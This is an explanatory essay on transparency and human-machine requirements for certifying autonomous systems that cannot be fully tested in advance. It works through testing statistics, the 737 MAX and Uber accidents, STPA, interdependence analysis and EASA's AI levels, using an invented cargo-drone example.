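# Transparency and human-machine requirements for autonomous systems that cannot be fully tested in advance

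## Why testing is not enough, and what is asked for instead

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind, and others include drones, military vehicles and robots at nuclear sites. An authority normally has to approve such a machine before anyone may use it where people could get hurt. For ordinary machinery, that approval relies largely on testing. The maker runs the product in the conditions it will meet and checks whether the number of failures is within a limit. Autonomous systems meet more situations than anyone can test beforehand, so engineers and regulators now also want the people around the system to have the information they need about what it is doing, and evidence that those people can act on that information in time. These demands are written as transparency requirements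 and human-machine requirements. Most of the experience in writing them comes from aviation, road vehicles, defence and medical devices.

### The vocabulary, with a cargo drone

Suppose a company wants to fly medical supplies between a depot and a hospital with a drone that can change its own route when it meets a storm or another aircraft. (This example and its numbers are invented.) The route-changing software is the *autonomous component*, the part of the system that chooses actions without a person approving each one. A supervisor on the ground watches several drones and can veto a new route. The *human-machine system* is the component together with the people who operate, supervise or depend on it, and the designers treat it as one thing to design and test. Here, those people are the supervisor, the ground crew and the hospital staff. The company also states the range of conditions in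 which it intends the component to work, such as daylight, moderate wind and a mapped corridor. This range is called the *operational design domain*.

*Transparency* means that a named group of people can get the information they need about what the drone is doing, why, and how far they can rely on it. The group is named because different people need different information. A supervisor needs to know within seconds that the drone has turned north, while an accident investigator needs the sensor record from before the turn, perhaps months later. An *explanation* is a statement or display that shows a person how the system reached a particular output, such as "storm ahead, rerouting north" on the supervisor's screen. *Interpretability* is how well people who inspect the model can understand its internal workings. A drone that runs on an opaque neural network can still display explanations, and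 some of them may be false.

Suppose the company's safety argument depends on the supervisor vetoing any route over a school before the drone flies it. The veto is a *credited human action*, something a person must do in time for the argument to hold. It calls for *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A *runtime monitor* can back up the supervisor by checking the component's inputs, outputs or confidence during use and raising an alarm or triggering a fallback, such as an immediate landing.

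The remaining terms concern approval. *Verification* is checking that the drone meets its written requirements, and *validation* is checking that the requirements, and the drone built to them, serve the real need. A drone could meet all its written requirements and still arrive too late to help the hospital. *Certification* is the authority's formal decision that the company may use the drone for a stated purpose, and a *means of compliance* is a method the authority has agreed to accept for showing that the drone meets a rule. The company sets out its evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a *safety case*.

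### How long a test would have to run

Let the highest rate of dangerous failures that the authority will tolerate be *p* per hour. If failures occur at random at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−pt). Testers want that chance to be small, so that a test without failures is evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. For the customary 95% confidence, they set e^(−pt) = 0.05, which gives t = −ln(0.05)/p, or about 3/p hours.

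A tolerable rate of one failure in a thousand hours requires 3,000 test hours without a failure, which a small fleet could fly in a few weeks. A rate of one in a billion hours requires three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years for a single machine. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p hours, where p is the tolerable failure rate per hour.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), is the classic statement of the problem. It considers a typical requirement for flight-critical equipment, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A single unit on test would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce its first failure. Testing ten thousand units at once would still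 take 114 years, and it is usually too expensive to test more than ten.

Butler and Finelli also found that testing would still take too long if one extrapolated from how software improves as testers find and fix bugs. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

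The other way around this problem is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. No one can establish independence at the required level by experiment, because the experiment would have to run about as long as a test of the whole system.

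Specialists have largely accepted this. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, lists statistical testing as "highly recommended" at the most demanding safety level, although another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

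*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research institute RAND, applies this calculation to cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using 3/p with miles in place of hours, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To measure the rate to within 20%, rather than only bound it, they would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison for either.

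The American robotaxi company Waymo has since driven about that far. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and, by the company's count, 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths alone. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles, examines injuries, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries partly because there were enough miles to test those outcomes statistically. Waymo leaves cities with too few miles out of its published charts. The company drove all these miles with nobody at the wheel, after regulators had allowed it to, so the officials who gave the first permission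 did not have this record to go on.

The RAND calculation treats a car as though nothing were known about it except how far it had driven without an accident. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list objected, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance, and that the realistic question is how much confidence the driving adds. This objection seems right, but it does not make testing sufficient. The same writer granted that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe run depends heavily on the confidence one started with. Much of the burden of proof therefore falls on whatever justified that initial confidence.

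### What the test hours leave out

The calculations above assume that test conditions match conditions of use, that testers can recognise a failure, and that the machine tested is the same as the one in service. None of these assumptions is safe for a system that learns from data, operates in uncontrolled environments and receives regular updates.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), which reports on a series of American workshops, describes environments that have no clear boundaries, evolve, sometimes change abruptly and may include adversaries. Nobody can list every situation that might arise in such an environment, so nobody can test them all. Developers know that roadworks exist, for example, but cannot list every form they take. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, and in a separate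 incident a Waymo tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The incidents did not make the company's 270 million miles any weaker as evidence, but an average over that distance gives little information about an uncommon condition. Quartz (2026) had reported in July that analysts saw a similar limit in the company's data, which came from pre-mapped urban roads.

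Learned behaviour causes a different problem. In conventional software, engineers write down what the program should do for every input and trace each requirement into the code. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that the written requirement for a learned component tends to be broad, such as "identify humans within an image". The training data then becomes the real specification, and it may not match what the designers intended. Specifying the correct output for every input would solve this, but designers who could do that probably wouldn't need machine learning. Testers also can't assume that a learned model will handle an input correctly because it handled similar ones correctly. A bridge that holds under ten tonnes and under twelve will also hold under eleven,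 but a learned model's output can change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs, so passing tests on both is little evidence that it will handle the inputs between them.

Updates add to the testing problem. When engineers fix a fault in ordinary code, they can usually confine the change and retest only the part they touched. Retraining a model alters its behaviour across all inputs, including those it handled correctly, and Adelard concludes that developers must repeat all the testing each time. Read strictly, the 3/p requirement starts again from zero with every release. That is probably too strict, since a new version normally resembles the old one, but how much of the old evidence to carry over is a matter of judgement. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so the old miles in its record may come from a somewhat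 different machine. Fixes also don't always work. Similar freeway incidents had led to restrictions and corrective actions in May 2026, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions" in spite of them.

### What faster testing can recover

The RAND study itself called for other methods to supplement road tests, and GlobalSpec listed accelerated testing, simulators, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies among the candidates. Speed does help, up to a point. Butler and Finelli worked out how much by keeping the time to test one input at a tenth of a second and varying how often the system takes an input in service:

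| Inputs in service | Expected test time for a one-in-a-billion failure chance over ten hours |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |

Full testing is feasible for a system that makes one decision a day. But a flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't change that rate. They must also judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

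Cheaper computing has made long tests more practical since 1993, but only in simulation. In the drone illustration, 10,000 simulated copies, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete three billion flight hours in about four months. The company would then know only the failure rate inside the simulator. If its builders left out one hazard that brings down a real drone every million hours, the true failure rate is at least a thousand times the one in a billion they report. Simulation saves time and lets testers repeat scenarios too dangerous to stage over a town, but it cannot test situations that nobody thought to include. Tests that involve the supervisor also cannot be sped up, because a person needs as long to notice a bad route in a simulator as in real operation.

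### Trustworthy with the people it has

This last difficulty is central to Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. Tate counts a system as trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what its makers intended.
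2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. When it works with the people it is meant to work with, they dependably employ it correctly.

Ordinary product testing deals with the first two. The third can fail while the machine works perfectly. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are bad at this, so the car is not trustworthy, however good its software. In a less obvious case from medical imaging, software that marked suspected cancers improved doctors' performance in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without raising detection rates, and some outcomes got worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

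Adding a human supervisor therefore does not easily solve the problem of an untestable component. Adelard makes the same point about safety drivers, who protect people only if they can recognise that the car is driving unsafely in time to stop it. Topcu and colleagues add that the handover between machine and operator can itself cause dangerous failures.

Tate also criticises the common advice to "build in" trust through design features such as transparency. On this view, trust is several different things. A regulator needs justified confidence before authorising use, an operator needs appropriate reliance, and the public wants reassurance about side effects. An explanation that helps one group will not generally help the others, and no developer working alone can produce all of these attitudes. Part of this disagreement is about wording, because Tate also holds that designers must settle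 the machine's side of the interaction early, since later changes to training or screens cannot in general repair it. That is close to saying that the *grounds* for trust do have to be built in. Even so, somebody has to put operators in front of the system and find out how they use it.

Tate proposes that extra outputs and explanatory models are useful precisely when they improve people's appropriate reliance or increase a stakeholder's confidence in a claim of the assurance case. This test is stricter than most talk of transparency implies, and it has the merit that a display can fail it. For example, if the drone's screen showed a confidence percentage beside each new route, the percentage would fail the test if supervisors vetoed the same routes with or without it and no claim in the safety case relied on it.

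Splitting one large claim into several smaller ones also reduces the amount of testing needed. For the invented drone, suppose the software proposes a dangerous route less than once in 1,000 hours, the runtime monitor misses fewer than one such route in 1,000, and the supervisor misses fewer than one in 100. Failure-free runs of 3,000 flight hours, 3,000 monitor trials and 300 supervisor trials would support these figures, each at 95% confidence. Multiplied together, the figures come to one dangerous flight in 100 million hours, a rate that no one could demonstrate by flying. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli warned about. Fog that obscures the drone's camera view may also cause the monitor to fail and blank the supervisor's video.

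To make such an argument hold, engineers first decide which human actions it will rely on and what each person must see, know and have time to do. From these decisions they write verifiable transparency requirements, first for the operator and then for certifiers, investigators and the public. They then check whether the system's reports about itself are true, prove what limits they can on its behaviour and its interaction with people, and run trials with its intended users. Finally, they assemble the evidence into an assurance case, submit it to the certifier, and keep it valid for as long as the system is in use.

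## Working out what the people must be able to do

The drone company's safety argument relies on a supervisor vetoing any route over a school, but the company has not yet shown that a supervisor can do this. It should find out before anyone designs the screens, because screens alone may not be enough, and the aircraft may have to behave differently.

### From hazard to credited action

The analysis starts with a list of hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. Operating scenarios are a good place to look for them. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to describe who does which task in each scenario. EASA includes scenarios in which the AI performs worse than it should, which are easy to leave out.

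For each hazard, the analyst then supposes that the person does nothing. If a runtime monitor would still land the drone safely, the safety argument can leave the person out. If harm would follow, the argument depends on the person, and the analyst writes down the credited human action. A usable statement specifies who acts, on what cue, by when, in what conditions and how reliably. For the invented drone, it might read: "When a new route crosses an occupied school, the supervisor vetoes it within 34 seconds of its appearing, in at least 99 cases out of 100, with four aircraft in flight." A statement such as "the supervisor monitors the flight" is useless because it gives no way to tell whether the supervisor has failed.

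Next, the analyst asks what the person must see, predict and control to perform the action. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that to intervene, people need to understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so, which the paper calls an illusion of human control.

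The last check is whether people have enough time to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on manual actions during fires, NUREG-1852 (2007), compares the time available with the time the crew needs, and adds a margin for conditions that a demonstration cannot reproduce. If the action doesn't fit within the available time, the company has to change the design or stop relying on the action.

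### Two accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's written hazard assessment had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure.

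In a September 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had tested this assumption. Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the pilots in the simulator did not get the stall warning that shakes the control column, or the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same sensor sets off. The accident crews had to deal with the movement and all of these warnings together. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a US House committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

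The design also limited what the pilots could see, predict and control. The Lion Air aircraft had no working alert to show that its two sensors disagreed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to expect the nose to drop again each time they corrected it. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that MCAS was using, as the procedure required, but at their speed they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace it.

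In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. It relied on the human operator to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert the operator.

According to the NTSB's final report, from November 2019, the car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause at that point to filter out false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone until about a second before the crash.

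The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. An attentive driver might well have stopped in time. But the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use, so Uber was in effect relying on the operator to notice the danger unaided after long stretches in which nothing happened. Tate singles this out as a task people do badly. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, removing the person who might have noticed that the operator was not watching.

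### Finding out who depends on whom

Interdependence analysis is a method for answering the questions about seeing, predicting and controlling, one task at a time. It comes from *Coactive Design* (2014), by the roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues, which names three properties that a person and a machine need when they work together:

- *Observability*: each can perceive the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the other has registered about the task and the surroundings.
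- *Predictability*: each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- *Directability*: each can influence what the other does.

The analyst breaks a task into subtasks and lists the capacities each one requires. A colour records how well the proposed performer can supply each capacity: green for fully, yellow for fully but with imperfect reliability, orange for only with help, and red for not at all. A second colour records whether a teammate's help is impossible, necessary, or useful for reliability or efficiency. Where help is necessary or useful, the analyst works out what the performer and teammate must observe, predict and direct for the help to be given.

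When the drone has to choose a detour, the component can plot a path around a storm, so it gets green for that. It gets red for judging whether a school is occupied, because its map shows the building but not the timetable, which the supervisor has. The supervisor must therefore be able to see which sites the new route crosses and how soon the aircraft will reach them, and must have a control that stops it. The component must also give the supervisor the remaining battery range of four aircraft, because a person can't work that out in their head.

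Johnson's team used the method to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, and came first of 26 teams. This is reasonable evidence that the method helps designers build a robot that people can work with, but weak evidence about safety, because it concerns one team in a contest where the only penalty for a mistake was lost points.

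### Treating the supervisor as a controller

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, works backwards from harm. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and Leveson and Thomas set out the steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers, each sending commands and receiving feedback. A human operator is one of these controllers. For every command, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe:

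| Way a command can be unsafe | The supervisor's commands in the drone example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No veto of a route over an occupied school |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Veto of a good detour, which sends the aircraft back towards the storm |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Veto after the last point at which the aircraft can turn |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Order to circle, left in force until the battery is too low to reach a landing site |

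The analyst then looks for reasons why a competent supervisor might do each of these. Megan France's *Engineering for Humans* (2017), an MIT thesis that extends STPA, divides the search into how the person chooses an action, what they believe about the system, and how they came to believe it. A supervisor might veto a route too late, for example, because the map shows the old route until the aircraft confirms the new one. Retraining the supervisor would not fix that. STPA can find such problems even when every component works as specified. Analysts can also ask the same questions about managers, such as those who decide how many aircraft one supervisor watches.

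Interdependence analysis shows where a person or machine could usefully help the other, even where no hazard would have prompted anyone to look. But it follows the task as the designers intend it, so it can easily miss cases where the supervisor vetoes a good detour. STPA identifies such vetoes but is less useful for dividing the work well, because it mainly produces a list of constraints on bad behaviour. Neither method measures time. STPA identifies a veto as too late but doesn't determine how long the supervisor needs, and an interdependence table for one aircraft is the same however many other aircraft the supervisor is watching.

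In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) diagram the activities of person and machine, mark every point where one passes information to the other, and check each point against a list of possible failures. Their example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They based the example on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The AI's recommendation might change too often, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. Larwood and colleagues find that such failures could lead the controller either to ignore the tool or to follow it without understanding it. The example shows how the method works, but not how many real failures it would catch. The method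 treats slow understanding as a failure, but analysts must work out for themselves how much delay is acceptable.

### Forty seconds and four aircraft

The drone company therefore has to work out the timing itself. In this invented case, one supervisor watches four aircraft, and after a bad reroute an aircraft reaches the school in 40 seconds. The table shows the elapsed time when one aircraft needs a veto and when two need vetoes at the same moment.

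| Step | Time taken (seconds) | First aircraft | Second aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Understand | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Decide | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Act | 3 | 28 | 48 |
| Aircraft responds | 6 | 34 | 54 |

With one aircraft, the supervisor has six seconds to spare. With two, the second veto takes effect 14 seconds too late, even if the supervisor notices both problems at once and switches between them instantly. If the supervisor notices the second problem only after dealing with the first, the second veto takes effect at 62 seconds.

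A harmless reroute can cause the same delay, because the supervisor spends 25 seconds noticing it, understanding it and deciding to leave it alone. The supervisor will be too late for a bad reroute if another aircraft rerouted in the 11 seconds before it. That window grows to 19 seconds if the supervisor cannot notice a reroute while doing other work. If each aircraft reroutes twice an hour, at random, the supervisor would be too late for roughly 2% to 3% of bad reroutes. The company's safety argument depends on the supervisor missing fewer than 1%, so these delays alone would exceed that limit even if nobody made a mistake. In practice the rate would be higher, because one storm can reroute all four aircraft together.

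Even with one aircraft, six seconds is a thin margin. If the figures in the table are averages, and the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six seconds, about one response in six will be late. To keep late responses to one in 100, the average total would have to fall from 34 seconds to about 26.

A louder alarm would help less than one might expect. If it cut noticing from eight seconds to two, the second veto would still take effect at 48 seconds. The supervisor can notice both problems at once but has to understand them one after the other, so time saved on understanding is saved once for each problem. If understanding each problem took five seconds instead of 12, the second veto would take effect at exactly 40 seconds, with no time to spare.

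The company could also change what happens when nobody responds. If the aircraft circled until the supervisor approved its new route, a slow decision would delay the delivery but would not send the aircraft over the school, so the safety argument would no longer depend on a fast veto. But circling beside a storm on a limited battery is also a hazard, and the company would have to analyse it in the same way.

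### What EASA's levels settle

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share authority with the person using them, where authority means being able to decide without the other's approval:

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under the person's direction | Full |
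| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the person as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Level 2 requires that the person can intervene in every decision. The drone's supervisor is permitted to veto any reroute, as Level 2B requires, but the timings show that the supervisor cannot do so when two reroutes come close together. EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one aircraft's flight after an alert. EASA also tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level. The drone therefore belongs at 3A. With one aircraft per supervisor, the same software might have qualified as 2B.

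A level describes the authority a person has, but somebody still has to check whether that person can use it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

Opinions differ on which step up the scale matters most. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) puts it between 2A and 2B, because no AI system in civil aviation yet shares tasks with people, negotiates with them and acts on its own initiative. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. That would seem to rule out 2B and everything above it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft, puts the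 biggest step between Levels 2 and 3. The blog seems right about credited human actions, because at 3A the person acts only after an alert. The alert therefore has to be reliable and early enough to use, and in Tempe it came far too late.

Issue 2 of the concept paper covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it has no objectives for the drone as it would really operate. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and more AI techniques, and took comments until August 12. The classification now also has a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background without dealing directly with a user or feeding into a decision. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, a separate automated system does the monitoring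 instead of a person. Delegating would remove the supervisor's time limit from the drone's safety argument, but the company would then need evidence that the overseeing system works. According to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the draft is guidance and EASA is still preparing its binding rules.

### Whether anyone can verify "shared situation awareness"

For Level 2B, Issue 2 sets nine objectives on teamwork between people and AI, numbered HF-01 to HF-09. (It treats explanations separately.) They are still a useful checklist for the drone company, although its system belongs at 3A. Each one asks the applicant to give the system a certain ability, and most need something added before an assessor could test them:

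| Objective | The system must be able to | What a test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own representation of the situation | Required contents, accuracy and refresh rate |
| HF-02 | Reinforce the user's awareness of the situation | A measure of awareness and a required improvement |
| HF-03 | Support shared situation awareness | A definition of agreement, and a rule for when the user is wrong |
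| HF-04 | Request a cross-check when procedures call for one | A time limit |
| HF-05 | Spot a poor strategy in a complex situation, argue for a better one and handle rejection | A standard for judging strategies |
| HF-06 | Diagnose an abnormal situation, explain the remedy and consequences, and handle the user's arguments | A list of faults to introduce |
| HF-07 | Detect a user's poor decision under time pressure, then alert and assist | A definition of "poor" and a limit on false alarms |
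| HF-08 | Propose alternatives and support its positions | A standard for the alternatives and a time limit |
| HF-09 | Change who does which task, or accept such a change | A time limit and confirmation of who has the task |

HF-04 comes closest to being testable as written, since an assessor can create a situation that calls for a cross-check and see whether the system requests one. HF-06 is also workable because EASA gives an example. An AI that issues clearances to aircraft by radio should be able to work out that its transmitter has failed and that nobody is receiving its messages. An assessor can disconnect the transmitter and see whether the system works this out. But both objectives require only an ability and set no success rate, so a system that diagnosed the transmitter fault one time in ten could arguably meet HF-06 as worded.

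HF-03 is harder to test. EASA defines shared situation awareness as a "collective understanding and perception of a situation", reached by combining what people and the AI can do. It accepts that an AI system has no awareness, only a representation of the situation, and says it keeps the term for ease of reading. An assessor would therefore have to compare what a person believes with what a machine has stored, but EASA does not specify which facts must match, how closely or how soon.

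The proposed way of complying with HF-03 can also pass a user's mistake on to the system. Applicants should ensure that the shared awareness reflects the user's, and that the system can modify its own picture of the situation when the user asks. Suppose the drone supervisor wrongly believes that a school is empty and changes the system's record to match. The two now agree, which appears to satisfy HF-03, but the drone flies over a full playground. Under HF-07, the system should detect the user's poor decisions, which it can hardly do after adopting the mistake behind them. An applicant could avoid this by keeping the system's own record separate from the user's correction and displaying any conflict. A careful applicant would probably do so, but HF-03 does not require it.

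EASA's objectives have to cover cockpits, control towers and much else, and EASA describes them as a first set rather than definitive guidance. Applicants have to supply the numbers, which the drone company would get from its time budget. It could replace HF-03 with a requirement that, in at least 99 cases out of 100, a supervisor with four aircraft in flight can correctly name the rerouted aircraft, the reason for the detour and every occupied site on the new route within 20 seconds of the reroute appearing. The system would also have to display any conflict between the supervisor's corrections and its own data.

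## Writing transparency requirements for the operator

An assessor can test the drone company's replacement for HF-03 with a supervisor, a screen and a clock, which is not true of most transparency requirements. "The system shall be transparent" gives the assessor nothing to test. "The system shall explain its decisions" is little better, since the company could meet it with a log file that nobody reads.

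### From the action to the information

The analyst starts from the credited action, works out what the operator must decide in order to perform it, and lists the facts that each decision depends on. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) does much the same for people in self-driving cars, going from their goals to the information they need. In the drone illustration the operator is the supervisor, and the action is vetoing a route over an occupied school:

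| The supervisor has to know | Information | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft has changed its route | Alert with the aircraft's name | Component |
| Whether the new route crosses a school | Old and new routes on a map, with schools marked | Component |
| Whether anyone is in the school | Timetable | Supervisor |
| How long is left to stop the aircraft | Countdown to the last useful veto | Component |
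| What the aircraft will do after a veto | Reason for the detour, fallback route, battery range | Component |

The last row, which is easy to forget, comes from the hazard that the supervisor vetoes a good detour and sends the aircraft back towards the storm. For the timetable row, a supervisor who has to open another window to look up school hours loses several seconds. The company could print the hours beside each school on the map, but the supervisor would still have to remember the Saturday fair, which no timetable lists.

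The table also helps the company decide what to leave out. Engineers might like to see how the component scored rejected routes, but a supervisor can veto correctly without those scores, so they don't belong on the main screen. Published lists tend to be longer. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which describes a system for supervising several drones, lists eight things people should be aware of for each machine: its goals, current tasks, intentions, status, progress, ability to adapt, reasons for adapting, and constraints. The list is useful for checking whether an analyst has missed something, but making it a requirement would give the supervisor 32 things to follow across four aircraft.

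Operators often know of needs that an analyst would miss. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* from MITRE, an American nonprofit that advises the government, includes a method for getting requirements from users. Walker, Dominguez and colleagues, most of them also at MITRE, turned research findings into general interface requirements under ten themes, including observability, predictability and directing attention. The company still has to add its own situations and numbers to these requirements.

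The numbers come from the time budget, in which the supervisor has 34 seconds to issue a veto and takes 28 on average. Suppose the company wants some margin, with 95% of vetoes issued within 28 seconds. If response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six seconds, as before, the average has to fall to about 18 seconds. Deciding and acting take eight of those seconds, so the display has to cut the time for noticing and understanding from 20 seconds to ten.

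### What, why and what next

Three schemes can help the company decide what to put on that display. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, sort the information an operator needs about an autonomous agent into three levels:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and proposed actions.
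- Level 2 is why, meaning its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen next, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty in the prediction.

Chen and colleagues adapted their levels from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, comprehend what it means and project what will follow. Each step in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate. They suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3.

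This is a quick way to find gaps. The drone's message "storm ahead, rerouting north" covers levels 1 and 2 but leaves out level 3, that the new route will take the aircraft over a school in 40 seconds. The supervisor needs that information more urgently than the reason for the change. Having to work it out from the map probably accounts for much of the 12 seconds spent on understanding.

Chen and colleagues also describe ways to make each level quick to read. In one prototype, a proposed path appears as a dashed line and becomes solid once the operator confirms it. In another design, the vehicles that can reach a target soonest have the largest icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the job, so an operator can see why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle.

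Uncertainty is harder to display. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. Chen and colleagues call the literature on the best format "anything but clear", though they tend to favour ranges and graphics over percentages alone. For example, the operator's map could shade the area the drone may have reached by the time a veto takes effect.

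The levels are useful for choosing what one operator should see at one moment. They do not specify who is responsible for what, and the original model covered only information flowing from machine to person. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) adds teamwork and two-way communication, so that a person who knows a constraint no longer applies can tell the agent to ignore it.

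### What designers, testers and users each need

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) identifies two main approaches to describing transparency: Chen's, which uses levels, and one that Joseph Lyons proposed in 2013, which uses dimensions. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, develop the second approach for verifying military systems. They call the dimensions facets, and set out what three groups need from each. In shortened form:

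| Facet | Designer | Tester | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention: purpose, priorities and style of interaction | Goal-based behaviour traces back to code | The style of interaction does not compromise safety, across many contexts | The design matches its intended use, and the interface is easy to use |
| Task: goals, progress and mistakes | Behaviour traces back to code, and the system performs well | The system meets performance standards in diverse scenarios | The user can see what the system is attending to and anticipate its next action |
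| Analysis: how the system reaches its results | The logic traces back to code | Behaviour fits the programmed principles in representative settings | The user can follow the logic and see why errors happen |
| Environment: conditions and the limits they impose | Sensors are accurate and sensitive enough to inform the user of changes | Changes in sensor data trace back to changes in the surroundings | The user knows how conditions alter what the system can do |
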